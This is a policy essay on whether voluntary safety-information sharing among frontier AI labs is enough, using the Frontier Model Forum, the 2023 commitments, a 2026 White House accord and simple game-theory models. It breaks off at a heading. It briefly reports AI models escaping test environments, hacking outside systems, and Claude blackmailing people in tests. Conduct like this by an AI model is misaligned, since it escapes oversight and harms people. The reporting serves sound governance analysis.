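# Is Voluntary Sharing of Safety Practices Between AI Labs an Adequate Safeguard?

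## What AI labs share about safety, and how the practice began

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete hard, but they also share some of what they learn about preventing those models from doing harm. For example, a company may warn the others about a trick that gets past its safeguards, or publish the test it uses to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The law mostly doesn't require companies to share this information with rivals. This voluntary sharing became an organised practice in the summer of 2023, and people disagree about whether it protects the public well enough or whether laws, outside audits and regulators are also needed.

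### Which companies count

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, code and reason across many tasks. Nobody keeps an official register of these labs. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes two competing ways to decide which models count as frontier. One compares abilities. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry non-profit through which the big American labs exchange safety information, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a new model can qualify without being the best in the world. The other counts the arithmetic operations that go into training, which legislators like because the number is hard to fake. European Union law presumes "high-impact capabilities" above 10^25 operations. California and New York set their threshold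 at 10^26, ten times higher, and use a revenue test of $500 million a year to identify large developers.

In December 2026 the label mostly means the six members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (through its lab Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That list is only a rough guide. The criteria on the Forum's *Membership* page admit firms that can "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, so a member need not have a leading model of its own. The list also leaves companies out. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 12 developers with models at or above the European threshold by June 2025, so at least six of them were outside the Forum.

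Outsiders can also acquire frontier abilities without the safety work that went with them. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that the student acquires the teacher's capabilities but not its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

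### Four kinds of information

Threat information covers attacks on models and the attackers themselves, including who is trying to steal or tamper with a model and how. A common example of an attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a safeguard. A model might refuse a direct request to write ransomware but comply when the request is disguised. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, so companies benefit from warning each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 lists jailbreak repositories, which are collections of such prompts, among the things the Forum's members had exchanged.

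Labs also share findings about what the Forum calls "capabilities of concern", model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking. As an example, Meserole told the subcommittee that Anthropic's model Mythos was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. Such a finding gives other labs good reason to check their own models, which are rarely far behind. Meserole said that the leading Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models at the start of 2026 all scored around 80% on the same software engineering test.

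Methods are ways of testing a model or making it safer. In July 2026 the Forum published a brief on testing for weapons and cyber risks in several languages. A safeguard that works in English can fail in another language, and a lab that shares how it tests for this saves other labs from having to work it out themselves. Methods also include training techniques. For example, a lab might generate artificial examples of a request its model handles badly, then use them for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of material.

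Norms are rules about how a lab should behave, especially about when it should delay a release. The Forum includes one in its entry conditions, which require a member to show that it reviews the safety of its models and that the review "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release. This norm is fairly weak because it lets each company decide when to delay or suspend a release.

### Knowledge and restraint

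A lab that learns about a jailbreak can fix its own model and loses nothing by doing so. The same is true when it learns about a better test or gets early warning of a dangerous capability. A lab can use this knowledge regardless of what its rivals do.

Restraint means doing less than one could, such as holding back a finished model or slowing the training of the next one. A company that does this alone loses customers and falls behind its competitors, and the public gains little if one of them releases an equally dangerous model the following month. So restraint usually requires an agreement, with some way for each party to know that the others are keeping it. Norms can involve either sharing knowledge or restraint. Anthropic shares knowledge when it publishes its rule for when extra safeguards become necessary, but if several labs promised each other to obey that rule, they would be agreeing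 on restraint.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They said that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the technical and governance tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that labs should start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

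Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) between what one lab can do alone and what takes several. Anthropic would act alone and immediately to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress would require coordination among labs in democratic countries, and Amodei warned that some forms of it are "legally challenging" and need government support. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that development should slow. ABC News, in the headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), added that putting the agreement into practice is harder.

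A good record of sharing information about jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would agree to hold back a product. Much of the debate about voluntary sharing misses this distinction, with one side praising the exchange of knowledge and the other complaining about the lack of restraint.

### Who gets to see it

Public release reaches the widest audience. Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each new model family, describing the model's abilities, known limitations and safety test results. It also publishes a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026, nearly all of them about methods and norms.

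Public release reaches academics, governments and developers outside the Forum, but also attackers. It does not guarantee that anyone takes notice. Meserole told Congress that the hacking abilities of the 2026 models "should not have come as a surprise", since published results had pointed to them for nearly two years, but that policymakers' awareness of the trend had been relatively low.

Some safety information is too dangerous to publish. A collection of working jailbreaks shows a lab what to fix, but it could also help criminals. True information that helps somebody do harm is usually called an information hazard. The Forum runs a private channel for sharing such material, open only to members, under an agreement that all of them signed in March 2025. Because the channel is private, outsiders have to take the members' word for what they share.

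Two labs can also work together directly, for instance by testing each other's models. Candour is easier when only two companies have to agree on the terms, but by default only those two learn anything. According to Meserole, many labs have similar one-to-one arrangements with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models before release. Those arrangements are also voluntary.

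### The summer of 2023

In May 2023 the US Vice President, Kamala Harris, called in the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss responsible AI. On July 21 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: those four plus Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a smaller AI developer. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien considered the announcement notable because it explicitly targeted frontier models, unlike earlier White House initiatives.

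The second of the eight commitments, on information sharing, was worded more loosely than most people probably assumed. Its heading, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits the companies to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get round safeguards. The text below the heading contains one definite promise, which is to establish or join a forum or mechanism for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices. The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about actual threats and new capabilities. The clause sets no deadline and no minimum, and it does not make anyone responsible for checking compliance.

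The government's fact sheet, archived in AGORA's collection of AI governance documents as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), is much blunter than the full text. In it, the companies "commit to sharing information" on managing AI risks with the rest of the industry, officials, academics and civil society groups. Someone who read only the fact sheet would conclude that a company that kept a serious jailbreak to itself had broken its word. That is hard to argue from the full text if the company had joined a forum.

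Two other provisions limited the commitments. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, so they did not cover existing systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, both of which were named in the text. The sharing clause mentions no particular model, so this limit arguably did not apply to it. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

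Voluntary sharing started out as a stopgap, at least on paper. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. Outside experts agreed. Within days, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed the commitments in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) and wrote that they must lead to binding regulation.

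On July 26, five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint statement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, listed three areas of work for the first year: identifying best practices, advancing safety research, and setting up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information among companies, governments and other interested parties. The founders modeled the information sharing on responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, in which whoever finds a flaw in a product tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before making it public. They also aimed to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. That aim is no longer among the mandates on the Frontier Model Forum's home page, which now cover best practices and standards, science and independent research, and information sharing.

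Not everyone saw the Forum as a safety body. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described it as a trade organisation, possibly the first real AI lobby, whose purpose was to help write the rules for its own industry. The Forum rejects the lobby label, and Meserole told Congress that it has a policy against lobbying, but it has the tax status that American law gives to business associations. The same testimony advised policymakers to strengthen existing information channels rather than create entirely new ones. That advice may not be lobbying, but it is a policy preference that suits an organisation running such a channel.

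After Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the members included six of the seven companies from the White House event, all but Inflection. The members did not sign an agreement on exchanging sensitive information until twenty months after the organisation's founding, once their lawyers and technical experts had settled what it should cover.

### Frameworks, audits and external control

The 2023 commitments lacked external control, meaning a constraint that a lab cannot waive by itself, such as a law, a regulator's order, a mandatory audit or liability in court. Some external control now exists. According to Rijo's summary, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger.

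The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting. It describes sharing as continuous, running in many directions and dependent on trust, whereas a report follows a particular event and goes one way, to an authority, usually because a law or an order requires it. Any sharing of near-misses that fall below the legal threshold for reporting would still be voluntary.

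A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The lab sets thresholds in advance and adds safeguards if a model crosses one. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it classed the reasoning version as High in biology.

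Anthropic has written two frameworks, one voluntary and one to meet legal requirements. The voluntary one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. The company revised it in February 2026 and can revise or withdraw it at any time; withdrawing it would break only the company's own promise. Its Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025 and exists to satisfy California's SB 53, which requires the company to have a framework of this kind, and other legal requirements.

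An audit is an examination by someone independent of the lab who has enough access to compare what the lab does with stated criteria. Audits can also be voluntary. Amodei has promised to let evaluators into Anthropic to verify whether it follows its safety practices, which is an auditor's job, but they would be there at the company's invitation. He wants governments to require the same of the other frontier companies, and under such a rule no lab could dismiss the evaluators. In June 2026, Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum and a supporter of the state transparency laws, had already called for more than disclosure. It wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that governments need to play a larger part.

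## The case for relying on sharing, and the tests of adequacy

Some people think that AI companies can handle safety well enough among themselves, and that new laws and regulators would add little. The best version of their argument is a composite, since different people hold different parts of it. It goes roughly like this:

1. The labs know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models.
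2. Methods of testing and protecting models change faster than legislators can write law.
3. A disaster at one lab would hurt the others, so each lab has a reason to help its rivals stay safe.
4. Customers, investors and employees punish a company that breaks its safety promises.
5. So good practice spreads from lab to lab without anyone compelling it.

### Who holds these premises

President Donald Trump shares the view that the labs know their models best. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, after meeting AI executives on September 29, 2026, Trump told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. The labs probably do know the most. But outsiders find it hard to get in partly because the labs decide who gets access, and a law could change that. Labs may also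 know about a risk and fail to act on it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued that law moves too slowly. He told reporters that the legislative ideas in an earlier report by the House's AI task force had been "rendered obsolete", and blamed both technological progress and an "elusive" consensus. Only the first reason concerns AI. His argument is strong against a law that prescribes a particular test, because the test may be useless by the time the law takes effect. It is weaker against a law like California's, which tells companies to publish their own safety policies and report serious incidents, because a company can update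 its policy whenever the methods change.

It is harder to find someone who says outright that one company's accident hurts the rest. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that developers were "moving together as one", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that "we all need to work together" to win the AI race safely, but neither quite made that claim. Events are better evidence for it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. Six companies then signed a promise to prevent such incidents, so Google, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also had to answer for a problem that had surfaced at other companies. However, companies that suffer from each other's bad news also have a common interest in keeping it quiet.

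Huang also stated the premise about reputation most briefly: "Safety is how trust is earned." Employees matter too. ABC News reported that industry leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology. The weakness of this premise is that people can punish a broken promise only if they hear about it. The warnings inside OpenAI became public when a newspaper saw company emails, months too late to prevent anything.

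Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and said that AI firms should police themselves. That doesn't quite follow from the arguments for self-regulation. Labs' expertise and speed might help them write better safety rules than Congress would, and fear of a shared disaster or a ruined reputation might lead them to keep those rules, but none of this shows that a lab tells its rivals what it has found.

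Since a country could have both voluntary sharing and law, the case for relying on sharing alone also depends on the premise that adding law would do more harm than good. Trump believes this. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an executive order on frontier models because he disliked the text, and said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The version he signed on June 2 set up what officials called a voluntary collaboration with the companies, according to Fortune (2026). The official reasoning, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them."

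### A substitute for law, or a trial of it

The stronger of the two claims for voluntary sharing is that it can replace external control, so AI needs no new laws, mandatory audits or regulator. Even supporters of this claim assume that ordinary law still applies. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would "nab" people who misuse models, and companies can still face lawsuits over the harm their models do.

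The weaker claim is that sharing is a useful complement to law, or a way to try out rules before a legislature makes them compulsory. This claim needs much less support. If several labs have used the same test for a year and found where it fails, a legislator who writes that test into law takes less risk than one who starts from nothing. The speed of technical change is an argument against detailed law under the stronger claim, but here it is only a reason to experiment first.

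Evidence that voluntary sharing does some good does not settle whether it is an adequate safeguard. People easily assume that if sharing helps, it is adequate, and the most important official document on the subject leaves room for this mistake.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The accord is the main official statement that the United States will rely on AI companies to regulate themselves. It is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

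Each company agrees to four layers of controls. First, the company monitors the capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) of its models during training and after release. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company also has to make sure that its models don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks whether the monitoring works and whether the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

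The six companies already followed several of these practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). To that extent, the accord recorded existing practice. Still, a promise to hire an outside auditor is more definite than the 2023 promise to "work toward" sharing information, because an observer can at least ask a company who its auditor is.

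The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. A company that dismissed its auditor the following week would face some embarrassment if anyone noticed, but no announced penalty.

The people involved read the accord in different ways. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Amodei stressed to reporters that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg, who does not usually ask for more rules, also called it "a start" and said it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do. The text is closer to Amodei's reading, since it says that writing the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. But it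 sets no date or condition for doing so. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and for now his administration is treating the accord as a substitute for it.

The accord contains very little about sharing. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of the wording, including the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". None of the four layers obliges a company to tell another company anything. If Meta's auditor finds that a safeguard fails, the auditor reports to Meta's board, and Google may never hear of it. In both Mascellino's and Deutscher's accounts, the only provision on dealings between companies is an agreement to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. That agreement covers methods and norms but doesn't commit any company to tell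 the others about a jailbreak, a dangerous capability or a near-miss.

So the accord is weak evidence for the argument at the start of this section. It shows that the US government is willing to rely on each lab to govern itself, but the 2023 commitments went further in getting labs to learn from one another. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but didn't sign the accord, while xAI and Nvidia signed it but aren't in the Forum. Only four companies both belong to the Forum and signed the accord.

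### From one lab's discovery to everyone's protection

To judge whether sharing is adequate, it helps to follow one piece of knowledge from the lab that has it to the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose that a model refuses to help with a biological weapon when someone asks outright, but helps when the same person spreads the request over ten innocent-looking conversations. Suppose also that a rival's model has the same flaw. Five things have to happen before the first lab's knowledge protects anyone from the rival's model:

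- **Find.** Somebody at the first lab has to look for the flaw and recognise it.
- **Disclose.** The lab has to tell someone outside the company, in enough detail to be useful.
- **Pass on.** The information has to reach people at the rival who can do something about it.
- **Adopt.** The rival has to change its model or its safeguards, which costs time and money and may annoy customers.
- **Check.** Somebody has to confirm that the change works, and that it still works after the next update.

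The accord covers the two ends of this chain and leaves out most of the middle. Monitoring helps a company find flaws, and the internal team, the auditor and the board committee all check, but only within a single company and on that company's own findings. The accord does not require a company to disclose a flaw to a rival, pass it on, or adopt a fix that somebody else discovered.

A chain of this kind is less likely to succeed than any one of its steps. As an illustration, if each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 33% of the time (0.8^5). For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

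A fix protects people even if nobody checks it, and the chance that the rival has fixed its model is about 41%, the product of the first four steps. The 33% is the chance that the rival has fixed its model and somebody has confirmed it. The lower number is more useful to a person deciding whether to rely on sharing, because outsiders can't tell an unconfirmed fix from no fix.

The example also suggests that effort should go into adoption and checking as well as communication. If labs became perfect at finding, disclosing and passing on, while adoption and checking stayed at 80%, the chain would succeed 64% of the time. That is nearly double the original figure, but better communication couldn't raise it further, because the remaining failures happen after the message has arrived. If a single step falls to 20%, the chain can't succeed more than 20% of the time, even if the other four steps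 are perfect.

### When failures go together

The assumption that the steps are independent is doubtful, because a company that is careless about testing is probably also careless about reading rivals' warnings. If half of all cases involve careful companies, which succeed at each step 95% of the time, and half involve careless ones, which succeed 65% of the time, the average per step is still 80%. The whole chain then succeeds about 77% of the time in the careful cases and 12% in the careless ones. The average is about 44%, up from 33%, so correlated failures improve the overall score here. But the average does not show that most of the remaining failures are now at the careless companies, which also have the least to contribute to an exchange.

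Correlation between failures matters more when people are counting on a backup. Suppose the first lab can pass on its warning through two channels, say an industry forum and a government body, and each works 80% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one works 96% of the time, and the chance that the whole chain works rises from 33% to about 39%. If they fail for the same reason, for example because the rival has no contact with either of them, the second channel adds nothing. A long list of forums, agreements and working groups is therefore less reassuring than it looks until we know whether they reach different companies.

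A lab also usually has more than one rival. Suppose that one of six labs finds and discloses a flaw, and each of the other five must receive the warning, adopt a fix and have someone check it. If every step, including the finding and the disclosure, independently has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five labs end up with a checked fix is only about 2%. Requiring all five is a harsh standard, since four repaired models are much better than none. But somebody who wants to misuse a model can look for the one that still has the flaw, and fixes at the other labs offer little protection against that.

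### Speed, independence and public accountability

The five steps leave out time. If a warning takes six months to produce a fix and the rival releases its model after two, all five steps have been completed but nobody was protected for the four months in between. Speed should be judged by how long the fix takes compared with how long the danger takes to arrive. For frontier models the danger can arrive soon, because the leading labs are often close together in ability. The argument that law is slow also applies to voluntary arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum's members took twenty months to sign their information-sharing agreement, whereas California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident.

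Independence depends on who does the checking and what happens to someone who reports bad news. Under the accord, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The company presumably chooses the partner, and the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. This is better than having no auditor, but much weaker than having one whom the company can't replace and who works to criteria the company didn't write. Trump signed the accord the same day he remarked that outsiders struggle to get into the models, yet this part of the accord depends on outsiders getting into them.

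Public accountability is a separate standard from independence, because an independent check can still be secret. People who bear the risk should be able to find out whether a company kept its promises, and to act if it didn't. On September 9, 2026, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. The letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected that nobody outside the process could read the framework, and also asked for transparency in how officials develop it. The request seems modest, because a government can publish the rules of a review without revealing working jailbreaks, which have to stay secret. Similarly, a company can announce that it fixed a serious flaw, and who confirmed the fix, without printing the prompt that exposed it.

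These standards sometimes conflict. A small private group can exchange warnings faster and more frankly than a public body can, but being small and private also makes it less accountable. An arrangement doesn't have to excel on every standard, but if it is meant to replace law, it has to provide the independence and accountability that law would have provided.

### Better than nothing, or good enough

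Much of the disagreement about voluntary sharing comes from people comparing it with different things. We can apply the earlier invented numbers to 100 serious flaws that one lab finds in a year and that a rival's model also has. For simplicity, we assume the rival fixes none of them without sharing. With sharing, the chain succeeds for 33 and fails for the other 67.

Defenders and critics of sharing can agree on every number and still reach opposite verdicts because they apply different tests. A defender compares sharing with no sharing and rightly concludes that the exchange did a lot of good and required few resources, since 33 confirmed repairs wouldn't otherwise have happened. A critic starts from the level of risk that people ought to accept. If a society decided that it could live with five such flaws a year, the critic would be right that 67 is far too many.

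Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the Department of Homeland Security, took the critic's approach when he compared AI with airlines. People consider an airline successful when its planes run on time and haven't crashed for as long as anyone can remember. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," he said in a story that ABC News carried. By his standard, it isn't enough for a lab to show that its warnings prevented some failures, just as it wouldn't be enough for an airline to halve its crashes.

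Some critics claim more than the comparison supports. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre at Harvard, said that the "only way" to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Taken literally, this implies that a shared warning reduces no risk, which is hard to believe. It would be more defensible to say that nothing else will reduce the risks enough.

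Neither comparison settles whether sharing can replace law. That requires comparing sharing alone with sharing plus the outside controls that a government could realistically impose. If a law raised disclosure and checking from 80% to 95% each and left the other steps alone, the chain would succeed about 46% of the time instead of 33%, and the stronger claim would fail unless the law was very expensive. But if the law made companies so afraid of liability that they disclosed only half of what they found, the chain would succeed only about 24% of the time, even with checking at 95%, and the country would have been better off with voluntary sharing alone. Critics who point to the 67 remaining flaws and defenders who point to the 33 repairs therefore still have to show how a law would change those numbers, which depends heavily on how companies decide what to disclose.

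## Why a lab shares or withholds what it knows

Suppose again that a lab has found a way to make its model help with a biological weapon, and that a rival's model has the same flaw. The rival gets a warning only if the first lab's leaders think it's worth sending one.

### Gains and costs

The most obvious reason for a lab to share warnings is that it can hope to receive some in return. Helping a rival avoid an accident may also protect the lab itself, because the public and legislators might blame the whole industry. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that labs also avoid redundant work when they exchange methods, and learn faster from failures when they tell each other about incidents and near-misses.

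Openness can also help a lab recruit, because many researchers want to publish. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites data from the firm Zeki Data on research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. DeepMind's share of them was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. DeepMind tightened its publication rules during the same period. But rivals were also offering more cash, OpenAI and Anthropic could offer stock before going public, and DeepMind was shifting from open-ended science to products. The publication rules may explain only a small part of the fall.

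But a lab may withhold what it knows because the information could help a rival catch up. A written warning also shows that the lab knew about the flaw, which could hurt it in a lawsuit, and some exchanges between competitors carry antitrust risk. Publishing safety findings can also bring bad press. Anthropic published test results in which its model Claude blackmailed people and contacted the authorities about users' wrongdoing. One commenter on the 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* recalled many news articles vilifying Claude and complained that Anthropic was "being punished" for its openness. Another thought the press had reacted to Anthropic's marketing, which seemed to present the behaviour as a feature.

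Some safety methods also make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers intended it as a safety technique, but it also made commercial chatbots possible. Details of an attack can help attackers. This is a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but a much weaker reason to hide it from other labs.

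### Two labs swap warnings

Suppose two labs each know of an attack that works on the other's model, and each fix is cheap. A warning is worth 5 to the lab that receives it. Sending it costs the sender 1 in staff time and legal review but brings the sender 2, because a scandal at the rival would hurt the sender too. These numbers are invented. Each cell gives lab A's result first.

| | B warns | B stays silent |
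|---|---|---|
| **A warns** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A stays silent** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each lab is better off by 1 if it sends the warning, whatever the other does. Sharing is therefore stable even if the labs dislike each other and nobody enforces it.

But this depends on a scandal at one lab harming both. If a scandal at B did A no harm, sending a warning would take 1 from A's payoff and bring it no direct benefit. Both labs would still prefer a swap (4 each) to silence (0 each), but each would do better by taking the other's warning and sending none. If B's customers moved to A after the scandal, A would have even less reason to warn B. An embarrassing product failure might well send customers to a rival, whereas a catastrophe would probably cause trouble for everyone. Labs therefore have a stronger selfish reason to warn each other about catastrophic risks than about ordinary ones.

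*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) analyses a case with two firms, where a break-in at one doesn't affect the other's profits. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security and what fraction of the resulting knowledge to share. Sharing costs nothing, and each firm tries to minimise its security spending plus its expected loss from a break-in.

In the simplest version of Gordon and colleagues' model, knowledge from the other firm is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. Suppose each firm wants protection worth 10. If both share half of what they learn, each spends 6.67 and receives 3.33 from the other, so both get the same protection for a third less money than they would spend alone. If A then stops sharing, B has to spend the full 10, while A still receives half of that and spends only 5. A gains by withholding, even though sharing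 costs nothing, because B now does more research that A can use. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, because of this free riding, the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) without extra incentives is no sharing.

Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for the other's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy in return. A firm that has to pay for its rival's break-ins will want to prevent them. A scandal that hurts both firms creates roughly the same incentive without anyone having to administer it, so the model probably underestimates how willing firms would be to share warnings of catastrophic risks. The model also leaves out the customers a firm might win after a rival's break-in, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this prospect would discourage sharing. The firms in the model choose how much to share only once, so neither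 can punish the other for holding back.

Fisher (2003) reported a more encouraging result from a Harvard model of the same year, in which companies that share data about attacks become less attractive targets. Sharing would then directly benefit the sender. However, Gordon and colleagues point out that the model doesn't consider free riding or the cost of providing security.

### Two labs swap delays

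Now suppose that each lab has finished a new model and promised the other to hold it back for six months of extra testing. A lab that delays loses 5 in sales but gains 2 from a lower chance of a disaster that would hurt both labs. Its delay is worth 6 to the other lab, which faces less competition and less risk.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | −3, 6 |
| **A releases** | 6, −3 | 0, 0 |

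Whatever B does, A is better off by 3 if it breaks its promise and releases. B is in the same position, so both release and get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither lab is reckless and each sincerely wants both to delay.

*Repeated play* can change the result. Suppose the labs face this choice with every generation of models, and each delays until the other breaks a promise, then never delays again. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, keeping the promise is worth 15 in total (3 ÷ 0.2), while breaking it is worth 6 once and nothing afterwards. With these payoffs, keeping the promise is worth at least as much as breaking it if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

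*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race with a similar structure. In each round, two companies each choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has an 80% chance of continuing after each one. Unsafe development earns a company more in any single round but adds to its own risk of losing everything it has earned. That gives each company a selfish reason to be careful. This reason is much weaker in the delay game because part of the harm from a disaster falls on the other lab.

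Repeated rounds give a lab too little reason to keep its promise when it thinks the race is nearly over. If it expects its next model to give it an unbeatable lead, it might put the chance of another meaningful round at 30%. Keeping the promise is then worth about 4.3, while breaking it is still worth 6.

*Visibility* matters because a lab can't punish cheating that it doesn't notice. For example, a lab might keep training in secret while appearing to pause. Suppose the chance of another round is again 80%, but the honest lab has only a 10% chance per round of noticing the other's cheating. A lab that cheats until the other notices can expect about 21, compared with 15 for honesty. The chance of noticing has to reach 25% before cheating no longer does better than honesty.

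*Penalties* can work even in a single round. Breaking the promise gains a lab 3, so a fine of more than 3 is enough to deter it if cheating is always caught. If the authorities catch only one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed 30. Labs would find it hard to fine each other, so the penalty would probably have to come from a government or a court.

### What trust can and can't do

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. The three, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, were writing about how much labs invest in responsible development, which is closer to the delay game than to swapping warnings. The conditions are:

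- **High trust:** each lab is confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** everyone gains a lot if all cooperate.
- **Low exposure:** a lab that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- **Low advantage:** a lab that cheats while others cooperate doesn't gain much.
- **Shared downside:** everyone suffers if nobody cooperates.

In a single round of the delay game, trust alone doesn't make delaying the better choice. Even if A is certain that B will delay, A gets 3 by delaying and 6 by releasing. In the repeated version, where there is an 80% chance of another round and cheating is plain to see, a lab that starts by delaying gets 15 if its rival does the same and −3 if the rival releases. A lab that starts by releasing gets 6 or 0, respectively. Delaying is then better if the lab thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to cooperate. Talks that build trust could therefore help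 a lot, but only once something else has made cheating on a cooperative rival worse than cooperating with it.

Law changes the payoffs in this framework. Regulation can remove the option of neglecting safety or fine a company for it, and liability makes cutting corners less profitable. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies pay for more of the damage their failures cause.

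Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also treat companies as interested only in profit, which they don't believe but use as a worst case. They acknowledge simplifying further by assuming that a lab either cooperates or doesn't, and that each lab understands perfectly what the other is doing. Real labs can delay a little, or test a little less than they promised, and a rival might not know whether that counts as cheating. But they warn that single-round games like theirs probably make cooperation look harder than it is.

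### When seeing a rival's progress helps

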